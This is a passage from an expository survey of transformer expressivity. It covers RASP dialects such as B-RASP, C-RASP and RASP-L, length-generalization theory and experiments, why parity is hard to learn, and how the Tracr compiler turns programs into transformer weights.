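RASP's dialects replace its unlimited operations with ones that theorists can match to a specific transformer. Yang, Chiang and Angluin created B-RASP, a dialect in which every value is true or false, for *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*. A program starts with one true/false sequence per letter, which marks where that letter occurs. Elementwise operations combine sequences with "and", "or" and "not". For each position, an attention operation finds the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition and copies a value from it. The programmer can restrict the search to earlier or later positions, and supplies a default value for when no position meets the condition.

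One of their programs recognises strings of round brackets nested at most two deep. In the first attention step, it marks every "(" that stands directly before a ")", along with that ")". In the second step, it checks that the next unmarked bracket after each remaining "(" is a ")", and that the previous unmarked bracket before each remaining ")" is a "(". In the third step, it looks for any position that failed. In "(()())", the program marks the two inner pairs, which leaves the outer brackets as a matching pair, so it accepts. In "((()))", which is three deep, it marks only the innermost pair. The next unmarked bracket after the first "(" is then another "(", so the program rejects the string.

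Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that B-RASP programs and transformers with hard attention, masking and no position encodings both recognise exactly the star-free languages. A language is star-free if one can build it from single letters using union, concatenation and complement, without the "repeat any number of times" operator. The language of repeated "ab"s is star-free because it consists of all strings of "a"s and "b"s that don't start with "b", end with "a" or contain "aa" or "bb". The language of strings with an even number of "a"s is not star-free.

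The step from transformer back to program depends on hard attention. If m vectors can occur before a layer, each position adds to its own vector a contribution from one of those m vectors or from none, so at most m(m + 1) vectors can occur afterwards. A two-letter alphabet gives 2 vectors, then at most 6, then at most 42. The number stays finite however long the input is, so a fixed set of true/false sequences can describe everything in the network. The argument fails for a head that averages, because it produces a new value for every proportion in which vectors can be mixed. The result also shows that a few bits per value are enough to handle nested brackets under hard attention. This contradicts a theorem by Yao and colleagues that the required precision grows with the input, but Yang, Chiang and Angluin report that one of the theorem's authors has confirmed an error in the proof.

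Because of this match, results from linear temporal logic, which logicians had linked to the star-free languages decades earlier, also apply to hard-attention transformers. Each added layer lets these networks recognize more languages. For example, checking whether a string over "a", "b" and "c" contains k + 1 "a"s in a row once the "c"s are deleted can be done with k + 1 layers but not with k. Sinusoidal position encodings with rational frequencies add some languages, such as strings of "a"s of even length, but not parity. If the mask lets each position attend to itself, as in standard transformers, a hard-attention network cannot tell "ab" from "aab".

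### C-RASP and counting

Hard attention cannot keep an unlimited count, so B-RASP cannot express Dyck-1 with unlimited nesting. To handle counting, Yang and Chiang introduced C-RASP in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024). They proved C-RASP equivalent to a temporal logic with counting and compiled that logic into softmax transformers with a causal mask and a BOS token.

A C-RASP program works with true/false values and counts. It can count the positions up to the current one where a condition holds, add and subtract counts, compare them, and choose between two counts depending on a condition. Comparisons produce true/false values, which the program can count in turn. The program accepts a string if its last operation is true at the last position. Unlike a RASP selector, the condition being counted cannot compare the current position with each earlier one.

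Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for brackets nested at most four deep. Without the test for that limit, it recognises Dyck-1:

```
opens    = number of "(" so far
closes   = number of ")" so far
bad      = opens < closes
bad_ever = number of positions so far where bad is true
accept   = (opens == closes) and (bad_ever == 0)
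```

The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, so a test of the final counts alone would accept it.

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| bad | F | F | T | F |
| bad_ever | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | F | T | F | F |

At the third bracket, `closes` exceeds `opens`. The fourth bracket makes the totals equal again, but `bad_ever` stays at 1 and the program rejects the string.

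A softmax head can do this counting because C-RASP only adds, subtracts and compares. At the third bracket, a head that attends evenly to the BOS token and the three brackets returns 1/4 for `opens` and 2/4 for `closes`. Both averages have the same denominator, so comparing them gives the same answer as comparing the counts. The BOS token's share, 1/4, stands for the number 1 when the program needs a constant. The differences between the averages still shrink as the input grows, and Yang and colleagues note that an operation without Hahn's smoothness property appears essential for running C-RASP programs. Layer normalization without the added constant is one such operation.

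C-RASP has no remainder operation, and no C-RASP program computes parity for strings of every length. If the number of 1s is capped, a program can compute parity by comparing the count with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to the cap.

Two levels of counting are enough for multiplication. Yang and colleagues encode 2 × 3 = 6 in a string like "xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY" (without the spaces), which has two "x"s, three "y"s and six "z"s. A C-RASP program checks that at every "y" the "z"s outnumber the "Z"s by the number of "x"s, and that at every "Y" the two are equal. Together with addition, this lets a program test whether a string encodes a whole-number solution to any polynomial equation. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a solution exists, so none can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string, or whether two programs always agree. Even someone who has a network's exact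 program may therefore be unable to answer simple questions like these about it.

### The effect of precision

Yang and colleagues distinguish precision inside attention from precision elsewhere in the network. C-RASP corresponds exactly to softmax transformers that keep a fixed number of bits outside attention but do not round inside it. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 theorem by Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang that programs with counts nested k deep correspond to transformers with k layers. The Dyck-1 program nests its counts two deep, matching the two layers predicted from RASP.

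If the network also rounds inside attention, it can no longer compare large counts. With eight binary digits after the point, for example, attention spread evenly over 1,000 positions gives each position a weight that rounds to zero. Yang and colleagues proved in 2026 that transformers with fixed precision throughout match a fragment they call C-RASP+, a result restated in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). C-RASP+ forbids negative coefficients, so a program can test whether a string has at least seven "a"s but not whether it has more "a"s than "b"s. Some papers, including the one by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, use "fixed precision" for the transformers that match full C-RASP, so the results only appear to conflict.

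C-RASP+ has the same power as a temporal logic whose only operator means "at some earlier position". That logic is part of the one that matches B-RASP, so every C-RASP+ language is star-free. With fixed precision throughout, softmax attention can therefore recognise only languages that masked hard attention can also recognise, but it may need far fewer layers. To recognise a string of exactly 1,000 "a"s, the temporal logic needs operators nested 1,000 deep, while C-RASP+ needs only one count. Zetzsche and colleagues report that one layer was enough in experiments.

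C-RASP+ matches the fixed precision of real hardware. Zetzsche and colleagues also show that, for inputs up to any chosen length, C-RASP+ can express any C-RASP program without an exponential increase in size. So C-RASP is still a reasonable description of transformers on real hardware, as long as inputs are short enough for the rounding not to matter.

### FO(M), an upper bound for higher precision

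Other proofs let the precision grow with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal studied log-precision transformers, whose numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens, or roughly ten bits for 1,000 tokens. They proved that anything such a transformer computes can be expressed by a sentence in first-order logic with majority, or FO(M). First-order logic has the quantifiers "for every position" and "there is a position", and FO(M) adds "for at least half of the positions". For example, to define strings of "a"s followed by equally many "b"s, one can write that at least half of the positions hold an "a", at least half hold a "b", and no "b" comes before an "a".

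FO(M) can define parity by stating that exactly k positions hold a 1 for some odd number k, which is much like how Chiang and Cholak's network computes it. The theorem covers only one direction, so FO(M) may also define tasks that no log-precision transformer can do. FO(M) has the same power as uniform TC⁰, a class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve if their gates can take majority votes. Zetzsche and colleagues note that transformers stay within this class even when their precision grows polynomially with n, and that C-RASP covers only part of it.

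| Dialect | Attention | Precision | What it captures | Task outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-RASP | masked, one position per head | finitely many values occur | exactly the star-free languages | parity, Dyck-1 |
| C-RASP+ | masked softmax | fixed everywhere | exactly these transformers; counts up to a threshold | Dyck-1 |
| C-RASP | masked softmax | fixed, but no rounding inside attention | exactly these transformers; comparisons of counts | parity |
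| FO(M) | softmax | about log n bits | at least everything these transformers can do | evaluating Boolean formulas, if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as most theorists expect |

### Training and trained networks

An impossibility proof also applies to training, because no training method can find weights that do not exist. But a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same layers, heads and position encodings as their parity network, and these failed to learn the task, as did transformers with many other settings. When they varied the one weight that computes the share of 1s, the prediction error oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent would struggle to recover the solution even from nearby.

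Training can also find a solution that works only for the lengths in the training data. Chiang and Cholak trained networks to check whether a string starts with a 1. Those trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing at length 1,000, because the weight on the first position became too diluted. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the string's length, solved the problem completely. When they trained English-to-Vietnamese translation networks on short sentences and tested them on long ones, the same change raised the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4.

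Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that if a small transformer can run a given C-RASP program, a larger one can learn the task from a number of examples roughly proportional to its layers times its width. However, their learner draws random weights until a set fits all the training data, which is infeasible for a network of useful size. The bound may explain why tasks like Dyck-1 are easy to learn, but it doesn't describe gradient descent. Another line of theory, which connects C-RASP to length generalization, also assumes an idealised learner.

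The existence of a program also does not show that a trained network uses it, as the networks that learned bucket sort illustrate. The proofs that turn transformers into programs apply in principle to trained networks that fit the idealised type, but the resulting program can be far too large to read. Yang and colleagues' translation into C-RASP+ can produce a program exponentially larger than the network, and they leave open whether a compact translation exists. Researchers who want readable code from trained networks have therefore turned to other methods, including another dialect, D-RASP.

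## Using programs to predict which tasks transformers generalize on

A short RASP program computes parity for strings of any length, but trained transformers fail at the task. RASP can therefore express too many tasks to predict which ones transformers will learn. Researchers have removed operations that transformers seem unable to learn, then tested whether the remaining tasks are the ones on which transformers show length generalization, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training data. A transformer that succeeds on longer inputs has probably learned a general procedure rather than one tied to the training lengths.

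### What RASP-L forbids

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues introduces RASP-L, a causal dialect of RASP. The value at the last position of a program's output is the next token, and the program then runs again with that token added to the input, as a language model does.

RASP-L restricts ordinary values to eight-bit integers, from −128 to 127. An elementwise operation on one such value has only 256 possible inputs, so a feed-forward layer could memorise it as a table. The restriction also prevents programs from packing a whole input into one large number.

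A RASP-L program may compare two positions and move one step forward or back, but it may not add positions, halve them or convert them to ordinary numbers. These limits exist because a transformer learns its position vectors in training. Vectors that make halving possible for positions up to 20 may not do so at position 50, so a program that halves positions could need different weights for each length. The same rules apply to the counts from `selector_width`, because a program could otherwise get its position as an ordinary number by counting all earlier positions. A program also may not compare counts from two separate calls. RASP-L adds one new feature, which lets `aggregate` return the smallest or largest selected value instead of the average.

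Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of these restrictions may seem contrived, and their own program for finding the more common of two symbols breaks one of them by comparing counts of 0s and 1s from separate calls. The limits of RASP-L are therefore partly a matter of judgement, which makes it hard to show that a task has no RASP-L program.

### A short program for sorting, and none for parity

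The program for sorting distinct numbers takes one line in the original, or two in the notation used for RASP:

```
larger     = select(tokens, tokens, >)
next_token = aggregate(larger, tokens, min)
```

Suppose the input is "4 12 3 7 >", where ">" marks the start of the answer and counts as smaller than every number. Each position selects the tokens larger than its own and returns the smallest of them.

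| Last token | Larger tokens so far | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| > | 4, 12, 3, 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 12, 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 12, 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 |

The program would turn "3 3 5" into "3 5", so it works only if no number repeats. No number repeated in the experiments.

The RASP program for parity can't be written in RASP-L, which does not allow division of a count. Averaging the bits doesn't help, because RASP-L rounds the average down to a whole number, which is 0 unless every bit is 1. A RASP-L program can't imitate the two-state automaton for parity either, because the automaton takes one step per bit and RASP-L has no loops.

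Copying a string is easy or hard depending on whether its tokens repeat. If no token repeats, an induction head is enough. In "a c d b > a c", it finds the earlier "c" and returns the "d" after it. In "a b a a b > a", two of the earlier "a"s come before a "b" and one comes before another "a", so the program would have to work out which position it has reached, which requires arithmetic on position numbers.

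### The conjecture and its conditions

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained to near-optimal performance on an algorithmic task is likely to generalize to longer inputs under these conditions:

1. Realizability: a single causal transformer can do the task at every input length.
2. Simplicity: that solution can take the form of a simple RASP-L program.
3. Diversity: no shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but fails on other inputs.

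The idea behind the conjecture is that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared this notion of simplicity with another, the degree of a polynomial. They trained a transformer to decide whether all 20 bits of an input were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in the training data, so the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data leaves them out. The shortest RASP-L program searches the whole input for a 0, because excluding the last five bits would take extra code. When the researchers placed a 0 among those five bits, the transformer answered correctly every time.

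### Results on longer inputs

In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers with learned position vectors on inputs of every length up to a maximum. They counted an answer as correct only if every token was right, and usually reported the median of 20 runs.

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | yes | 50 | near perfect at 100 |
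| Mode (the most frequent token) | yes | 10 | 50 per cent at 60 |
| Copying distinct tokens | yes | 40 | perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | yes | 35 | strong at 50 |
| Copying strings of two symbols | no | various | failure at 50 |
| Addition | no | various | no better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | no | various | no better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

The split matches the conjecture, although the results for copying and sorting extend only 10 to 15 tokens beyond the training length. Parity is also a poor test, because the conjecture concerns networks that have learned the task at the training lengths, and the networks trained on parity could not fit even the training data.

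The counting task shows why the diversity condition matters. Networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all. A program that always stops after the same number of tokens would fit such data.

### Changing the format of a task

If the conjecture is right, rewriting a task so that it has a shorter program should improve generalization. Zhou and colleagues tried this on addition by labelling the digits and writing the answer from right to left. The sum 54 + 37 becomes "a5b4+a3b7>", and the answer is "b1a9". The network can match digits by their labels, so it needs no arithmetic on positions. It adds 4 and 7 and writes 1. It then adds 5 and 3, plus a carry because the previous pair came to more than 9, and writes 9. If the previous pair had come to exactly 9, the network could use the digit already written to determine whether that pair had received a carry, since the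 digit would be 0 with a carry and 9 without one.

Writing the answer in the usual order is harder because the first digit can depend on every carry. In 381 + 619, for example, a carry passes through all three positions. A RASP-L program for this order exists but is much longer. With labels, networks generalized with both orders on randomly chosen numbers, which rarely produce long chains of carries. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains, most networks that wrote the answer in reverse made no errors once the training data went beyond 40 digits. Networks that wrote it in the usual order generalized to these sums only after Zhou and colleagues changed the training data to include chains of all lengths.

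The conjecture fits both outcomes for the usual order, since a lack of diversity can explain the failure and correcting that lack can explain the success. Nobody can check the diversity condition in advance, because finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably infeasible. This makes the conjecture hard to refute with a single failure.

For parity, the network writes intermediate results on a scratchpad, as language models do in a chain of thought. After "a0b0c1d1e0>" it writes "+c-d+", where "+" means even and "-" means odd. It starts at even, then for each 1 writes the letter before it and the updated sign. Each new sign depends only on the previous sign, so no step needs a loop. Some networks trained on up to 30 bits were perfect at 50 bits, as were all of those trained on up to 40.

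Scratchpads don't always help, though. On parity, a scratchpad that had the network write a sum modulo 10 before its answer produced no significant generalization. On mode, one that had the network sort the tokens made even the final answer less accurate. Both scratchpads require a more complicated program than the scratchpad with signs, which supports the idea that a scratchpad helps only if it simplifies the next step.

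### A version that allows proofs

Zhou and colleagues had failed to find a short program for the hard tasks, but proving that none exists requires a fully defined language. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore used C-RASP, the dialect based on counting, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They added two kinds of positional condition. A periodic condition depends on a position's place in a repeating cycle, such as whether the position is even. A local condition depends on the distance between two nearby positions, which lets a program count, for example, the places where a "b" directly follows an "a".

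Their theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner considers all transformers that give the correct output on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and chooses one that nearly minimises a penalty on layers, heads, numerical precision and weight size. The penalty also includes a term that discourages attention between distant positions that depends on position alone. Without this last term, a network could give arbitrary scores to pairs of positions too far apart to occur together in training, and these scores would cause errors on longer inputs.

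The theorem states that if C-RASP with these conditions can express a task, then for all large enough n, every transformer the learner chooses is correct on inputs up to length n, twice the length of its training data. The penalty keeps the solutions simple enough that they represent only finitely many algorithms, even though their position vectors may grow. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, which rules it out, so eventually only correct ones remain.

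Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks lie outside this class, including parity, copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers. For copying, they split an input of 2N symbols into two halves and measure how much information about the first half is needed to process the second. In the idealised networks, C log N bits are enough, where C depends on the network but not on N. Copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires N bits of information, which exceeds C log N for any C once N is large enough. On such tasks, the network's size, precision or weights must keep increasing as inputs grow. This does not strictly rule out generalization from length n/2 to length n.

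The guarantee is of little use for copying distinct tokens over a fixed alphabet, because a string without repeats can't be longer than its alphabet. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, that also covers training on a growing vocabulary. This could matter for scratchpads with labels, since longer inputs need more labels.

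### How the predictions fared

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. On eight algorithmic tasks, the transformers generalized where C-RASP predicted they would. The 17 regular languages are a harder test, because finite automata recognize all of them and earlier theory had not explained why transformers succeed on some and fail on others. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized on exactly the 13 languages that have programs.

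One of the four consists of strings of "a", "b" and "e" in which the last symbol other than "e" is a "b". An automaton only has to store one symbol. A C-RASP program can check symbols a fixed distance back or count over the whole past, but neither is enough to find the most recent "a" or "b" when any number of "e"s may follow it. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses this limit to explain persistent errors in FlipFlop, a similar memory task.

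The theory also correctly predicted that some tasks need position vectors. For example, recognizing strings of "a"s of even length requires a periodic condition, and transformers without position vectors failed to generalize on this task.

Huang and colleagues chose each network's size and training settings by trying increasingly complex ones until one performed well on inputs shorter than 100 symbols. Their positive results show that some setting generalizes, but a typical training run may do worse. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same split at greater lengths. Its networks trained on strings of up to 200 symbols, and those learning languages in C-RASP stayed accurate on strings of up to 500. On the other languages, accuracy fell steadily with length across random starting points.

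### Why parity is hard to learn

C-RASP separates parity from easier tasks but doesn't explain why training fails on it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, base their explanation on sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all inputs. Parity on 101 bits has a sensitivity of 101. Majority, which asks whether there are more 1s than 0s, has a sensitivity of about 8 at the same length, because a single flip changes the answer only when the counts are nearly equal.

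Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must lie in a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the error. In their experiments, as inputs got longer, the error surface around the trained network became steeper for parity but didn't change significantly for majority. This fits Chiang and Cholak's finding that the error oscillates rapidly around their hand-built solution. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) suggests that parity is steep because a feed-forward layer that computes it from a count has to alternate between "even" and "odd", which produces high curvature.

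The explanation also accounts for why the parity scratchpad works, because each step depends on much less of the input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that the steepness drops sharply with a chain of thought.

These results describe the region around a solution, not the path gradient descent takes towards it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) still presents a rugged error landscape as only one possible reason for the failure. Sensitivity also can't explain every failure. Transformers don't generalize on the task of finding the last symbol other than "e", although in a random string the answer usually depends on just the final few positions.

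### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success from some length onwards but doesn't give the length. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) asked whether that length can be calculated from the task's complexity. Their learner is given every string up to length N with its correct answer and returns the simplest program that fits. It can fail only if two sufficiently simple programs agree on all strings up to length N and differ on a longer one. The required N is therefore the greatest length at which two such programs can first differ.

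For finite automata with c states, N = 2c − 2 is enough. Parity needs two states, so a learner that prefers small automata can identify it from strings of at most two bits. Whether a program counts as simple depends on the language it is written in. Parity is among the simplest tasks for automata, but C-RASP can't express it. C-RASP is the better guide to transformers because its predictions match the experiments.

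Chen and colleagues also found bounds for two restricted kinds of C-RASP. If T limits the size of the constants in a program, one-layer programs need strings of length at most proportional to T². For two-layer programs, the exponent of T grows with the number of heads.

Yang and colleagues proved in 2026 that no such bound exists for C-RASP in general, even with two layers. An algorithm that could calculate N could also decide whether two programs always agree, by running both on every string up to length N, but no algorithm can decide that. The required length therefore grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. The earlier two-layer result still holds because it excludes constant terms, such as the 4 in a check that at most four brackets are open.

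The positive fragment C-RASP+, which matches transformers with fixed precision throughout, has a bound on the length of strings a learner needs, but the bound is exponential in the size of the program. For example, a program that accepts only the string of 1,000,000 "a"s can store that number in 20 binary digits, but a learner must see a string of a million symbols to identify it.

Both are worst-case results. The proof for full C-RASP relies on programs that encode polynomial equations and don't resemble sorting or majority. But the results show that no training method can guarantee perfect generalization on every C-RASP task from a training length fixed in advance. They may also help explain why even successful networks fail on long enough inputs. Yang and colleagues give an older example in which training length mattered more than model size. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters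 could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, but training on 30 digits could let them generalize to 60.

### How many examples

C-RASP doesn't limit program length, although simplicity was one of the original conditions, and this leads to a false prediction. C-RASP can express the parity of strings with at most k 1s, so it predicts that transformers will generalize on this task for every k. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that transformers fail to do so in experiments even at k = 50.

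Zetzsche and colleagues resolve the conflict by considering program size. For k = 50, the parity program must compare the count with 26 even numbers, but a program that tests for more than 50 1s only has to store the number 50, which takes six binary digits. They proved that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the smallest C-RASP+ program. Their bound therefore grows exponentially with k for parity, but only polynomially for the threshold test. In their experiments, the threshold test generalized much better than parity. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that capped parity needs that many examples, but it makes program size relevant again.

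In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) consider the number and length of examples together for fixed-precision transformers. They describe the difference between the learned network and the target as an automaton that can never return to a state it has left. If the automaton's longest chain of states has C steps, any number of strings shorter than C may fail to reveal a disagreement between the network and the target.

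Very few strings of length C are informative. With two symbols and C = 10, the guaranteed share of random strings that reach the end of the chain is 1 in 1,024. At length 20, it is 59 per cent, so doubling the length reduces the number of examples in the bound by a factor of about 600. At much greater lengths, extra length helps little and extra examples matter more.

Henry and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks with ordinary gradient-based methods and evaluating them on strings five times as long as those in the training data. Using longer training strings often greatly reduced the number of strings needed. More complex tasks required more and longer examples, as predicted, while the size of the network had relatively little effect. However, they kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, and the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic numbers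 for a real model.

All these guarantees assume an idealised learner, and gradient descent may reach a different solution or find none. The evidence that C-RASP can predict the results of real training therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

### What happens inside the network

A correct prediction doesn't show that the network runs the predicted program. Zhou and colleagues present their conjecture as a claim about behaviour and leave open whether the weights of a trained network resemble those of a compiled program.

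They did look for signs of the counting program by feeding random numbers to trained networks after the prompt. A network that follows the program should begin with the start number, add 1 to whatever number came last, and stop only after the end number. The networks almost always passed the first two tests, even at lengths beyond their training data. But some networks trained on short sequences failed to stop after the end number, and some stopped too early. Their failures on long inputs seem to come mostly from the stopping rule.

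This is good evidence that the networks had learned most of the procedure, but a different mechanism can produce the same outputs, as in Weiss and colleagues' sorting networks. Researchers have to examine a network's weights and activations to find out which mechanism it uses. Those who extract programs from networks that generalize have begun to do this.

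## Tracr: from program to transformer weights

The RASP tool stops at a diagram of layers and heads. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, goes on to calculate every weight, and the result runs as an ordinary transformer. No training takes place. The user supplies a RASP program written in Python, the set of tokens that may occur in the input, and a maximum input length. The compiler then works in six steps:

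1. It turns the program into a graph of operations.
2. It lists the values that each operation can return.
3. It translates each operation into a feed-forward block or an attention head.
4. It assigns these blocks and heads to layers.
5. It lays out the residual stream and connects the blocks and heads to it.
6. It writes the weight matrices.

The main example is `frac_prevs`, a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

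```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", `is_x` is [1, 0, 0, 1], and `prevs` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The output is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2]. The value at "c" is 1/3 because one of the three tokens so far is an "x".

### The graph and its values

In the graph for `frac_prevs`, an arrow runs from `tokens` to `is_x` and another from `indices` to `prevs`. Arrows from both `is_x` and `prevs` run to `frac_prevs`, the output. The graph shows only which results depend on which, so the order of the lines in the code no longer matters.

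Tracr then works through the graph and lists the possible values of every s-op. The lists are finite because there are a finite number of tokens and positions. For a version of the program with two letters and inputs of up to three tokens, Lindner and colleagues give the values {0, 1} for `is_x` and {0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1} for `frac_prevs`. The compiler's simple rules sometimes include values that never occur. In a program that sorts up to five numbers, one variable counts how many tokens are smaller than the current one. Tracr allows for counts from 0 to 5, although the count can't exceed 4.

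This step fixes the network's maximum input length. The `frac_prevs` program is correct for inputs of any length, but a network compiled for five tokens cannot represent a sixth position. For longer inputs, the user has to recompile the program, which produces a wider network.

### Two ways to store a variable

RASP doesn't specify how a transformer should represent a value. Tracr offers two encodings, and the programmer chooses one for each s-op. A categorical variable, the default, has one dimension of the residual stream for each possible value. The dimension for the current value holds a 1 and the others hold 0 (one-hot encoding). A numerical variable has a single dimension that holds the number itself. With inputs of up to five tokens, `frac_prevs` can take 11 different values, so it would need 11 dimensions as a categorical variable but only one as a numerical variable.

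The encoding limits what an attention head can do with a variable. The average of the numbers 0 and 1 is 1/2, but the average of a one-hot "a" and a one-hot "b" is half of each, which doesn't represent any letter. A head can therefore copy a categorical variable only if it reads from at most one position at a time, as in the program for reverse.

Queries and keys must be categorical. When both are one-hot vectors, their score is a single entry of the matrix W_QK, so the matrix can encode any true-or-false condition on a pair of values. If both were single numbers, the score would be a multiple of their product, and no such multiple is 1 whenever the numbers are equal and 0 whenever they differ.

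For the letters "a", "b", "c" and "x" and inputs of up to five tokens, the compiled `frac_prevs` network has 14 dimensions:

| Dimensions | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens:` a, b, c, x, bos, pad | 6 | the token, one-hot |
| `indices:` 0 to 4 | 5 | the position, one-hot |
| `one` | 1 | the constant 1 |
| `is_x` | 1 | a number |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | a number |

The first 12 come from the input and include the BOS token, a padding token for short inputs, and a constant that later layers use to add a fixed amount.

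### Feed-forward layers as lookup tables

Tracr turns an elementwise operation on a categorical variable into a lookup table, with one entry in the weights for each input value. The table for `is_x` is simple enough to need only one neuron. The neuron reads `tokens:x`, which is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and copies that value to `is_x`.

If an operation takes two categorical variables, the block needs a neuron for every pair of values. A neuron that computes ReLU(u + v − 1), where u and v are the dimensions for two particular values, returns 1 only when both values are present. Its second set of weights then writes the output for that pair. An operation on a letter and a digit needs 26 × 10 = 260 such neurons. Tracr builds functions of three or more variables by chaining functions of two.

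For a numerical variable, the block divides the number line into intervals around the values from step 2. The first set of weights detects the interval that contains the input, and the second set writes the matching output. Inputs between those values may produce a wrong output, but they don't occur in a correct run.

Tables of this kind let Tracr handle RASP's unrestricted elementwise operations, but they need neurons that aren't visible in the RASP program. For example, computing the parity of up to five bits only requires a table that maps the counts 0 to 5 to "even" or "odd". Tracr computes new weights for each maximum input length, with a longer table when the maximum is larger. This is consistent with the impossibility proofs for parity, which concern a single set of weights for inputs of every length.

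### Selectors as attention heads

To compile a selector, Tracr starts with a matrix of 0s and 1s, which Lindner and colleagues call the direct attention matrix. Its rows correspond to query values and its columns to key values, with a 1 wherever the comparison is true. For `prevs`, these are the five positions, and the matrix is

| Query index | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
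| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This matrix alone would not reproduce a RASP selector. A selector may mark no positions for some query, and `aggregate` then returns a default value. But softmax weights always sum to 1, and if all scores are 0, the head spreads its attention evenly. As DeepMind explains in the code's documentation, a row with no marks would then behave like a row in which every position is marked.

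Tracr therefore requires a BOS token at the start of every input and gives it a score of its own. The full matrix is

W_QK = 100 × (D + β · x_one · x_bosᵀ)

where D is the direct attention matrix, and x_one and x_bos are vectors with a single 1, in the dimensions `one` and `tokens:bos`. Every position has a 1 in `one`, while only the BOS position has a 1 in `tokens:bos`. The second term therefore adds β to the score of the BOS token for every query and leaves all other scores unchanged. Tracr sets β to 1/2 when the head should read from the BOS token only if nothing else matches, and to 1 when the head should always include it.

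The factor of 100 makes the softmax behave almost like hard attention. A marked position scores 100, an unmarked one scores 0, and the BOS token scores 50 or 100. Suppose that four tokens follow the BOS token, that one of them is marked, and that β is 1/2. The weight on the marked token is

exp(100) / (exp(100) + exp(50) + 3)

which differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²². Without the factor of 100, the scores would be 1, 1/2 and three 0s. The marked token would then get a weight of only 0.37, against 0.22 for the BOS token and 0.41 for the three unmarked tokens together.

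With the factor in place, the weights for zero, one and two marked tokens are as follows. Entries given as 1 or as a fraction are accurate to within 10⁻²¹.

| Marked tokens | β = 1/2: BOS | β = 1/2: each marked token | β = 1: BOS | β = 1: each marked token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻²² | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the earlier "a b a" example, the head's scores differed by only 2, so when there were a thousand unmarked letters, most of its attention weight went to them. Here the smallest difference that matters is 50, so even a million unmarked positions would together receive less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the weight.

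For `frac_prevs`, β is 1/2. The BOS marker has no position number, so the first "x" is at index 0. The head computes these scores, and averages `is_x` with the resulting weights:

| Query | BOS | x | a | c | x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |
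| *Value of* `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The 14 × 14 matrix W_QK has only 16 non-zero entries. Fifteen are 100 and represent `prevs`, and one is 50, for the BOS token. W_OV has one non-zero entry, a 1 that maps `is_x` to `frac_prevs`.

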